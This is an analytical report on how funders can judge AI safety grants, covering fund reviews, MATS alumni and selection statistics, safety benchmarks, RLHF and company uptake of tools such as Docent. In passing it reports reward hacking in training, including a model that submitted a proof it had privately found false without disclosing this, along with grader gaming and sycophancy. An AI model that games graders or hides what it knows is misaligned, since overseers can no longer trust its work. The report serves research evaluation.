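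A funder that treats a lack of visible output as failure would therefore drop some good projects. If the six unclear grants succeeded as often as the rest, the funder would lose about four of 15 successes. If they succeeded half as often, it would lose about two of 13. The unclear grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others, so they made up 36% of the money. Emailing the six grantees would have cost very little by comparison.

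Easily visible output can also mislead. One of the two ratings Sempere published in detail was for Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. He couldn't measure those effects, so the rating is based on output. The other detailed rating, for a community centre in Moscow, relied largely on the organizer's own account.

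Grantees who had already done similar work did much better than those who hadn't. A track record would be a useful indicator for funders, since they can check it before the grant starts. But it also makes people easier to find online, so a review that relies on web searches may exaggerate their advantage.

Sempere kept most of his ratings private because he worried that a public failure would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if he had misjudged them. His reasons are good, but without the ratings, other funders can't check his judgments or learn which early signs correlated with success.

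### Later reviews of the fund

The fund grew quickly after the period Sempere studied. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran the fund. The 23 grants Sempere studied are less than 3% of all the grants it made.

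The charity Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reviewed the fund in 2023 and recommended it. Its reviews that year took about ten researcher-days each, including planning and correspondence. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the main reasons for the recommendation were that the fund had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and room to spend more money, and that no other option was clearly better. None of these reasons concerns what earlier grants had achieved. The charity also asked the fund to record more of its reasoning about grants. A donor who has to choose a fund this year can reasonably rely on such a review, because a sound process is easier to check than a fall in catastrophic risk. But the review can't show whether the fund looked for the right signs.

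Even a thorough review of the fund's results would have been useful for only a limited time, because its managers closed it when they left instead of handing the name to a new team. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* likewise says that the advisers' 2023 conclusion doesn't carry over to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different remit. The advisers will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027. This is another form of the comparability problem, since evidence about how one group reads early signs may not apply to the next. The new fund has promised quarterly public reports that include an assessment of impact, which would at least provide some evidence sooner.

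### What MATS reports about its alumni

A fellowship is easier to follow up than a fund, because it produces many people with similar training. MATS, the training programme whose alumni figures Coefficient Giving cites, publishes more follow-up figures than most programmes. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and over 7,400 citations. About 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. By September 2026, MATS listed 631 participants, more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and 75% of alumni in the field on its website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In its call for the following winter's applicants, MATS added that alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives.

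The 80% and 75% figures cover different groups, so the fall doesn't mean that people left. The 80% was for alumni who had graduated before 2025, as MATS explained in another announcement, and the 75% was for those who had graduated before 2026. If the older alumni stayed at 80% and the 2025 graduates made up a third of the later group, 65% of the 2025 graduates would be in the field. Some of the rest may have been looking for work. A funder comparing this year's figure with last year's should ask for both to cover comparable groups, such as everyone who had finished at least a year before the count.

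The citation total needs similar care. Papers increased by about half between the two announcements, while citations grew more than two and a half times, partly because old papers keep collecting citations. The total also includes every citation of work to which the programme only contributed. One paper featured on the website, about language models' tendency to flatter users, has 19 authors, one of whom the website singles out. A MATS fellow may have been essential to that paper, but its citation count doesn't measure the fellow's contribution.

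The averages also don't separate the few highest-impact participants from the rest, which is the distinction that matters most to a hits-based funder. A member of the MATS team thought it plausible that the best one to five people in the summer 2023 cohort accounted for most of its impact, and that nobody could judge this until 3 to 12 months after the programme. If so, the share of alumni in AI safety jobs could fall by ten points with little loss of impact, or stay at 80% even if the programme missed the few people who would have had most of the impact.

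### Who answers alumni surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of those who responded, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The share among all alumni could range from about 36%, if none of those who didn't respond worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

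MATS told a reader at the time that it was separately looking up where each former fellow worked, usually from public information. Doing this for everyone would mostly make up for missing answers, though it would work least well for people with little online presence, as Sempere found.

Counting a few people differently can also change these figures a lot. The survey report first gave the share of respondents working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) as 7%. Because of sign uncertainty, some funders would count such jobs as a harm. MATS later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person, because two of the original five had not finished a programme in the period covered and two others had answered after the data were collected. Including the two late answers would have given 3 of 74, or 4.1%.

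A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. In its analysis, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. The results need further discounting because the table lists 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% of it at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or someone made a mistake. MATS also claims that alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but skills come first in the table, with 32 mentions.

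### What fellows would have done otherwise

Even a perfect headcount would not show what the fellowship changed. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate how much it changed for them.

It may be better to ask fellows what they would have done without a programme at its start, before they have had time to form a favourable view of it. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report asking the 63 fellows at the start of that programme what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. Of these, 24% said they would be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would be doing it with one. Another 21% would have been working at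 a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes.

Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in the field and 37 would have been there anyway. The programme then added 43 people, a little over half of the 80. The number could be higher, because someone doing unpaid research alone for a winter may well give up by spring. It could be lower if those who planned to take classes or write software would have applied for safety jobs a year later. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in the work of the 37.

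New organisations provide some of the more convincing evidence of a counterfactual effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception and other risks, says on the MATS website that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that Apollo's founders got to know each other's work at MATS. This is a testimonial on a recruitment page, and MATS had an incentive to choose a favourable one. But Hobbhahn knows how his organisation started, and a funder could ask his co-founders whether they agree.

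Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would provide a better test. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 more people, who came close to getting in, on a waiting list. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of those on the waiting list had AI safety jobs two years later, the programme's effect on employment would probably be nearer to 20 percentage points than to 80. The comparison would still somewhat overstate the programme's effect, because mentors ranked the fellows higher, but it would require little more than looking people up.

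### A test that predicts admission

The figures on applications come from MATS (2026), an anonymous set of 31 analyses of the fellowship's selection data, dated 10 May 2026. The analyses use applications, mentors' ratings and publication records from several cohorts. The commentary contradicts the tables in places, so the tables are safer to rely on.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines how well a standard programming test, which many applicants took, predicts admission. It measures this by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

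| Cohort | AUC for admission | Rank correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Test scores predicted who got in, which is unsurprising because reviewers could see them, but not how highly mentors rated the fellows' work during the programme. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

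Part of the explanation may be restricted range. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and most of those did well on the test. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 40% of the fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't distinguish between people with perfect scores. If the correlation among all applicants is r, and the scores of those admitted vary u times as much, the correlation among those admitted is

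ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.16. In a cohort of 70, chance could easily move the measured correlation by 0.24 in either direction, so data from a single cohort wouldn't be enough to distinguish 0.16 from zero.

Across the three cohorts, though, the average correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error from roughly −0.23 to +0.06. Restricted range alone doesn't readily explain a figure that low, but the trade-offs reviewers make may help explain it. Suppose that programming and research sense matter equally to a fellow's work, and that reviewers admit everyone whose total on the two exceeds a high bar. Most of those admitted are only just above the bar, so the better programmers among them tend to have less research sense and about the same total. Programming skill is then a poor predictor of which fellows will do well, even though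 it matters as much as research sense. If reviewers give programming too much weight, the correlation can become negative.

The results are therefore better evidence for giving the test less weight than for dropping it. To measure the test's value, MATS would have to admit a few people with low scores whose other qualifications were no stronger than other people's.

Restricted range is a smaller problem when a programme accepts most of its applicants. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* concerns a student fellowship on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others. The organizers admitted about 15 of 37 to 40 interviewees in two cohorts, but most of the 22 in the spring cohorts. They expected scores to vary more among the spring fellows, so a failure to predict there would be harder to attribute to restricted range. A commenter replied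 that people who apply may already be much alike.

All the application information together predicted mentors' ratings better than the programming test did. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that it accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These figures overstate how well the application predicts ratings, because the analysis fitted its model to the same fellows whose ratings it predicted. With at least seven measures and only 55 fellows, as in the latest cohort, random numbers in place of the measures would account for about 13% of the variation on average.

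### Mentors' ratings and research plans

The case against the programming test also depends on how well mentors' ratings measure fellows' quality. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between them. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who like a fellow's work give higher scores in every area. Good researchers may also be better in all four areas. Either way, a funder that treated the scores as four separate signs of quality would count much of the same opinion four times.

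Mentors' ratings are also a poor way to compare cohorts. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found average scores of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9, and concluded that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection process does. But mentors who expect more of each new cohort would give similar scores even if the fellows were improving.

Fellows also write a research plan partway through the programme, and reviewers grade it. The plan is one of the few milestones in AI safety that anyone has compared with later results. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of −0.04 to +0.08 between plan scores and later publication in three cohorts of 76 to 100 fellows. That range covers both having any paper and the number of papers. Across the three cohorts together, the true correlation with having any paper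 seems unlikely to be above about 0.15. The scores agreed slightly better with mentors' ratings, but the agreement fell with each cohort, from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06.

Research plans can still be useful despite their weak link with publication. Writing one may help fellows notice problems early, and a plan for reducing risk could be excellent without leading to a paper. The graders also scored only fellows who had already passed a demanding selection, so restricted range applies here as well. But in the one field programme with data, scores differed little between fellows who later published and those who didn't, which is relevant to any funder that decides renewals by scoring research plans.

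Publication is itself a slow measure. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 12 of 87 fellows from cohort 9 (14%) with a paper, compared with 62% of those who stopped after the main programme in cohort 6. But the newer group had about six months to publish and the older one about two years, so the raw rates give a misleading impression of steep decline. Counting only papers that appear within a year of the end of each programme would make the cohorts comparable, but the latest figure would always be for a cohort that finished at least a year earlier.

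### Earning an extension

MATS is also an example of a staged grant. Its main programme lasted ten weeks in early 2024, and fellows could then apply to continue their research for four months. According to MATS, they needed an endorsement from their mentor, funding from elsewhere, and a research plan that selected alumni and contractors judged to be good. The funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied.

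The timing was sensible, because almost all of the fellows who continued felt they had only just built momentum by the tenth week and were far from having publishable results. A milestone that required a finished paper would have stopped nearly everyone. The mentors had watched the work for ten weeks and knew things that no indicator measures. But they were also generous. When asked how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, they gave an average of 8.1 out of 10, so an endorsement alone can't have narrowed the field much.

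Requiring fellows to get outside funding added a second opinion, though perhaps not an independent one. A funder would naturally ask the fellow's mentor, and might be reassured that MATS had already selected the fellow. If MATS then treats the grant as further evidence, the mentor's opinion has counted three times. The plan did add a separate judgement by different people, but later data suggest that such grades predict little about publication.

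The process also took up research time in a programme that lasted only ten weeks. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey complained that writing the proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken "quite a bit of time away from research".

MATS fellows who did an extension were more likely to publish. The table shows the share of fellows with at least one paper, by whether their last stage was the main programme or an extension.

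| Cohort | Main programme only | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
| 6 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
| 8 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |

The gap runs in the same direction in all four cohorts and averages about 20 points. Four more months of paid research should produce more papers. But the fellows who continued were also those whose mentors and funders thought well of them, and some who stopped may have taken jobs that gave them less reason to publish. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gap the extension caused.

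Fellows were slower to find jobs than to produce papers. About five months after the 2024 extension, 18 of the 36 fellows answered a follow-up. Of those 18, 61% worked full-time on AI safety, 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% (three people) were unemployed. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, although that was a common goal and mentors had thought 41% of the whole winter cohort could get an offer from a company's safety team. The gap may be due more to a shortage of jobs than to mentors misjudging talent. For funders, this means that hiring figures partly measure how many jobs are available, and could rise in a year when the fellows were no better.

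The extension has since become longer and easier to get. By 2026 MATS offered 6 to 12 months with funding included, and more than 80% of those who applied received it. Rejecting fewer than one applicant in five saves little money, so the decision now serves mainly to catch serious problems. That may be the right use of such weak indicators, since turning away even one person who would have done exceptional work could be a large loss. The 14 applicants MATS turned down in 2024 have now had more than two years to publish, find jobs or leave the field, and comparing them with the 36 it accepted would be an easy first test of whether the three requirements picked the right people.

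## Cases of safety research used by AI companies and governments

The indicators available to MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund came mostly from grantees themselves or from mentors who had worked with them. Whether companies and governments use the research depends on people with less reason to judge it favorably. A company that runs an outside tool on its own model uses engineers' time that could have gone into a product, and risks embarrassment if the tool misses a fault.

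*Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a case study by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, counts uptake only when a named outsider takes an action on the public record that requires some sacrifice and stakes something on the project's work. Passing citations and social media attention don't count.

In the worked portfolio, an AI company's request for the team's code raises the chance of a hit from 5% to 14%, but making the request takes only one email. The funder could instead wait for a company to run the method on a model before the model's release, which takes more effort and is assumed to happen in 30% of hits and 3% of other grants. If this happens, the chance of a hit rises to about 34%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 3.7%, because no company does this for 35 of the 50 hits.

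Even when a safety method is expensive to install, a company's decision to use it can be a misleading sign of how much it improves safety, because companies prefer methods that also help them sell their products. Suppose two methods each cost $200,000 to install. The first would bring in $250,000 from customers and improve safety by an amount the company values at $50,000. The second would bring in nothing but improve safety three times as much, which the company values at $150,000. The company would install the first and reject the second.

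Much of the use of safety research is also private. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, claims in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its research has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but it names no company or practice. The claim may well be true, since companies often ask outside researchers for confidentiality. A funder could ask FAR.AI for details in private, but other donors would then have to trust the funder's account.

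A company or government may publicly cite safety research that changed none of its decisions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with its own view of how much AI was speeding up its research. This agreement makes Anthropic's view more credible, but outside tests affect a decision only if the company would have acted on a disagreement. The Transformer article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that such tests achieve little when the company has no obligation to listen.

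### Training models on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely adopted piece of safety research and among the most disputed. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

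Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of an action and a system might do harm before anyone noticed. But he wanted the basic method working before he tried harder ones, such as having AI systems help people judge. His team finished its first language-model project in 2019, and colleagues later used the method in OpenAI's products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback among the company's training techniques.

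This work took place inside a company, but a funder that had paid for it would have seen nearly every sign of success it could hope for. Critics say the same success sped up commercial AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

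Christiano gave less credit to RLHF than to the chat format, easy access and the public's failure to notice how good earlier models were. He thought OpenAI could have produced a similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. Habryka said this was probably the crux of their disagreement, and later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as evidence against it. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best technique. This is suggestive evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product that worked and one that didn't, but only if the guess is right.

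Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Habryka put yearly investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his estimated $10 billion increase was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed that the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020 was a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AI several times more than ordinary investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

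Another commenter argued that RLHF research was neutral at best. If others would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers had changed nothing, and if not, they were to blame for the faster progress. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but this also limits his defence. If RLHF arrived two years early, so did its commercial uses and its help to later safety research. A funder who claims the whole benefit can't excuse the harm by saying someone else would have caused it.

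Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught up. Some critics feared that RLHF hides faults by teaching models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. He answered that researchers could still study models trained without it.

Christiano and Habryka agree that companies adopted RLHF and that it made models more useful. Christiano sees the adoption as groundwork for harder safety research, while Habryka sees it as a push towards dangerous systems, so it is uncertain whether the net effect was good or bad. More adoption would increase both the benefit and the harm. To decide between their views, a funder would need to know which later safety methods depended on RLHF and how much it sped up AI progress.

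### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Companies also take up safety benchmarks, and a rising score looks like progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measured anything other than general ability. They combined 12 capability tests into one score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that higher scores always meant safer behaviour.

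| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
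| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first three benchmarks in the table behaved much like capability tests. A company could raise its scores on these three just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as advances in safety. On the last two benchmarks, more capable models behaved worse.

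The Brier score, which penalises the gap between a model's stated probabilities and the right answers, works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model but can mislead when used to compare different models. Across different language models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a simpler measure of calibration error. A grantee could therefore use the Brier score to show that a method improves calibration on one model, but a company couldn't use it to show that this year's model is better calibrated than last year's, because a better score might only reflect higher accuracy.

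The models in that study are now old, and later findings are more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to one another. Tests of refusing harmful requests were a clear exception, because the models that did best on them also tended to refuse too many harmless requests. Results were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

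Their findings on BBQ, a test of social bias, matter most for judging uptake. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might pick John because it reasons badly and not because it is biased. Rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. By a count of company use it would be among the most successful bias benchmarks, even though it seems to say little about bias. (Shared general ability may explain some of the match with reasoning, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge.)

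Safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, may measure safety or just capability, depending on the benchmark and even on how it turns results into a score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. R-Judge, one of the four, has models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, even though they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

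Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge completed more multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several other benchmarks, where more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave unprompted. Safety scores on such tests don't simply rise with general capability, so a gain would be better evidence of safety work than a gain on tests where scores do.

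Small samples can suggest patterns that aren't there. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A funder that compares the handful of leading models on two benchmarks could easily make the same mistake.

### Docent in company documents

A tool is easier to follow through company documents than a general training method. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, announced Docent on March 24, 2025. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) describes how it helps people analyse transcripts of AI agents to find broken tasks, faulty set-ups and unexpected behaviour. Anthropic named Docent in the Claude 4 system card two months later, in May. Uptake took one to five years in the hypothetical interpretability grant, but a tool that saves time on existing work can evidently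 spread much faster.

Anthropic wrote that it had used Docent and its own tool, Clio, to review a sample of the models' behaviour during training. It found examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task to earn its reward, and tasks that Anthropic had accidentally made impossible. In one of these tasks, the model had to prove a mathematical inequality. It worked out in its private reasoning that the inequality was false, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this.

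These findings were useful to have before a release, but Anthropic didn't separate what Docent found from what Clio found, or say in its account of the review what it changed as a result. By contrast, it reported using a few prompts from the conversations of an automated auditor, which its own researchers had built, in further training to reduce concerning behaviour. A similar report about Docent would have been much stronger evidence of impact.

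Anthropic continued this kind of review with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, sampling several hundred thousand training transcripts and using an earlier Claude model to summarise them and flag anything worrying. It cited its own 2025 research as the source of the tools. Using a similar process for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic did not mention Docent in either account. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic and OpenAI had not named Transluce's tools in any flagship system card since Claude 4, and the UK's AI Security Institute had built a similar free tool, Inspect Scout.

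The cards are consistent with three possibilities. Anthropic may have switched to tools inspired by Docent, in which case Transluce changed how a leading company checks its models. It may already have been developing its own tools and used Docent for a few months until they were ready. Or its staff may still use Docent for other work.

Transluce reports far more use than the cards show. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, its fundraising page, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR among more than 25 organisations that have used Docent. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented there that Docent "has been influential". Ethan Perez of Anthropic also praised Transluce, but for other work. About 20% of Transluce's funding was earned revenue, so some outsiders value its work enough to pay for it, though this figure doesn't show how much of the revenue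 came from Docent. Transluce itself doesn't treat popularity as success, and wrote that failure would probably mean making good tools that have plenty of users but don't fundamentally change how people understand AI systems.

Companies' use of outside testers is easier to trace than their use of tools. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. Anthropic gave the UK institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs a section each in the Opus 4.6 card, so readers can at least tell who ran which tests. Apollo's head says the organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, so this is one of the few cases that can be traced from a training programme to a company's safety report.

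### Bill text and an ignored memo

Governments publish more of their decisions than companies do, so their use of research can be easier to check. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, recalls a grantee that presented 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, it said that only four had led to any action, even in part. The teams behind the best projects he has assessed could point to wording in an enacted law and show that it came from their work.

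Suppose a policy institute proposes an unusual three-part definition of a serious AI incident, and the same definition appears in a bill six months later. The funder can check that the institute published the definition before the bill was first drafted, search for other possible sources, and ask the legislator's staff where the wording came from. If the definition survives every amendment, the funder has about the strongest evidence it can get linking the institute's work to the outcome, and few policy citations provide evidence this strong.

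Even so, the staff may have chosen the definition because it suited what they already planned to do, much as Nunn and Lugar's aides were working on their own plan before the foundations' report reached them. The definition may also be a minor or harmful part of the law.

An organisation told Lewars that someone it had placed in government had written the memo that went to the US National Security Council on an AI safety decision. By then, he says, the administration had already ignored the memo and done the opposite. The story is unverified. Lewars doesn't name the organisation, the official or the decision, and the organisation had an interest in making its placement look important.

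If the story is true, a funder counting placements, or memos that reached senior officials, would have recorded a success even though the administration didn't follow the memo. The placement could still prove useful, because advisers lose many arguments and may win a later one. If the administration had followed the memo, the organisation could have claimed influence even if officials had already made up their minds. To judge the memo's effect, the funder would need to know which way officials were leaning before they read it. Earlier drafts can show this for a bill, but an outsider may never find out for a confidential memo.

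### Safety researchers inside companies

Hiring someone whom a grant helped to train is another costly form of uptake, since the company pays a salary. Supporters of such jobs argue that safety staff can study unreleased models, bring in outside methods and object before a release. Anthropic's release process for Claude 4 gives this argument some support. One team tested the models for dangerous abilities, another criticised the first team's report, and both the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy. After the tests, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone making weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter and more expensive safeguards than it had used for earlier models.

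The company would have had no basis for that decision without people to run and interpret the tests. But readers can't tell from Anthropic's summary whether the second team's criticism changed anything, and the two executives made the final choice. The example also doesn't show what one extra hire adds to an existing team.

Critics reply that safety researchers at these companies often end up improving the product. Their main example is the dispute over RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety, and suspected he would have declined to work on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to commercial success. Christiano countered that safety researchers speed up AI only a little, because they are a small fraction of the people working on it and aren't trying to speed it up. That may be true on average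 but false for the few researchers whose methods everyone adopts, the same researchers a hits-based funder most hopes to support.

A well-known safety team may also give a company credibility with customers and officials, even if managers overrule it whenever its advice is expensive to follow. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, shows that the evidence can be mixed. Anthropic's August 2026 report included a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company, but it also disclosed a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Critics could fault the safety staff for failing to prevent this, while supporters could argue that nobody outside the company would have heard of it without them.

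The number of alumni hired by AI companies doesn't show whether their work does more good than harm. Suppose ten alumni join AI companies. Seven do safety work worth 1 unit each, and three later move to capability work that does 2 units of harm each, for a total of 7 − 6 = 1 unit. If one of the seven also moves to capability work, the total falls to 6 − 8 = −2, while the number of hires stays at ten. A funder should therefore ask what each person works on a year or two later, and whether anyone on their team has the authority to delay a release.

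### Better records of use

A case history can show that a company used a piece of research, when it did so and sometimes what it found. One well-documented case can also refute a general claim. RLHF, for example, shows that research can be adopted almost universally without agreement that it did good. Cases can't show how often uptake leads to safer decisions, because grantees write up the work that companies adopted and companies rarely announce the tools they tried and dropped. To measure that rate, a funder would have to choose a set of grants before knowing the results and follow every one.

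Companies could make each case more informative with little extra work. Suppose Anthropic had run Docent and Clio on the same 1,000 transcripts, and Docent found 40 problems and Clio 30, with 25 found by both. Docent would have found 15 problems that Clio missed, and Anthropic could record how many of those led it to repair a task or change the training. For outside tests, a company could write down its planned release decision and safeguards before seeing the results, then note any change. If it stopped using a tool, it could briefly state why, so that readers could tell a tool that failed from one the company had copied.

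Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so companies may be more willing to show it to an auditor than to publish it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Transluce and other evaluators have released a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. FutureSearch expects such standards to be the main way that undisclosed uses of safety research become public.

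A funder can ask engineers who used a grantee's tool what faults it found that other tools had missed. Grantees may suggest their friends, so the funder should choose whom to interview and ask to see an example of a fault the tool caught.

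## Forecasts and surveys about which indicators to use

Before making a grant, a funder can also ask people to predict its results, and later compare the predictions with what happened. Staff at Open Philanthropy began doing this in early 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, they wanted to state the predictions already implicit in their decisions and check how accurate these were. Written predictions also make indicators easier to interpret. If a team hires two researchers within six months, a grants officer who thought this 90% likely learns little, but one who thought it 20% likely should change her view of the team.

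### Predictions about grants at Open Philanthropy

At Open Philanthropy, the officer who recommends a grant writes up the case for it on a form with an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false. One officer had given an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and another a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the work "very good" after two years. Most of the published examples concern outputs, outcomes or opinions of the work, so even perfect forecasts of them would not show how well such signs track impact.

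The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as staff predicted. The clearest exception was the eight predictions above 90%, where only slightly more than half of the events happened. Assuming that five of the eight happened, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time if each event had an independent 95% chance, so the overconfidence is probably real. Staff seem to have been slightly too sure in the other direction as well, since events given an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

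Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

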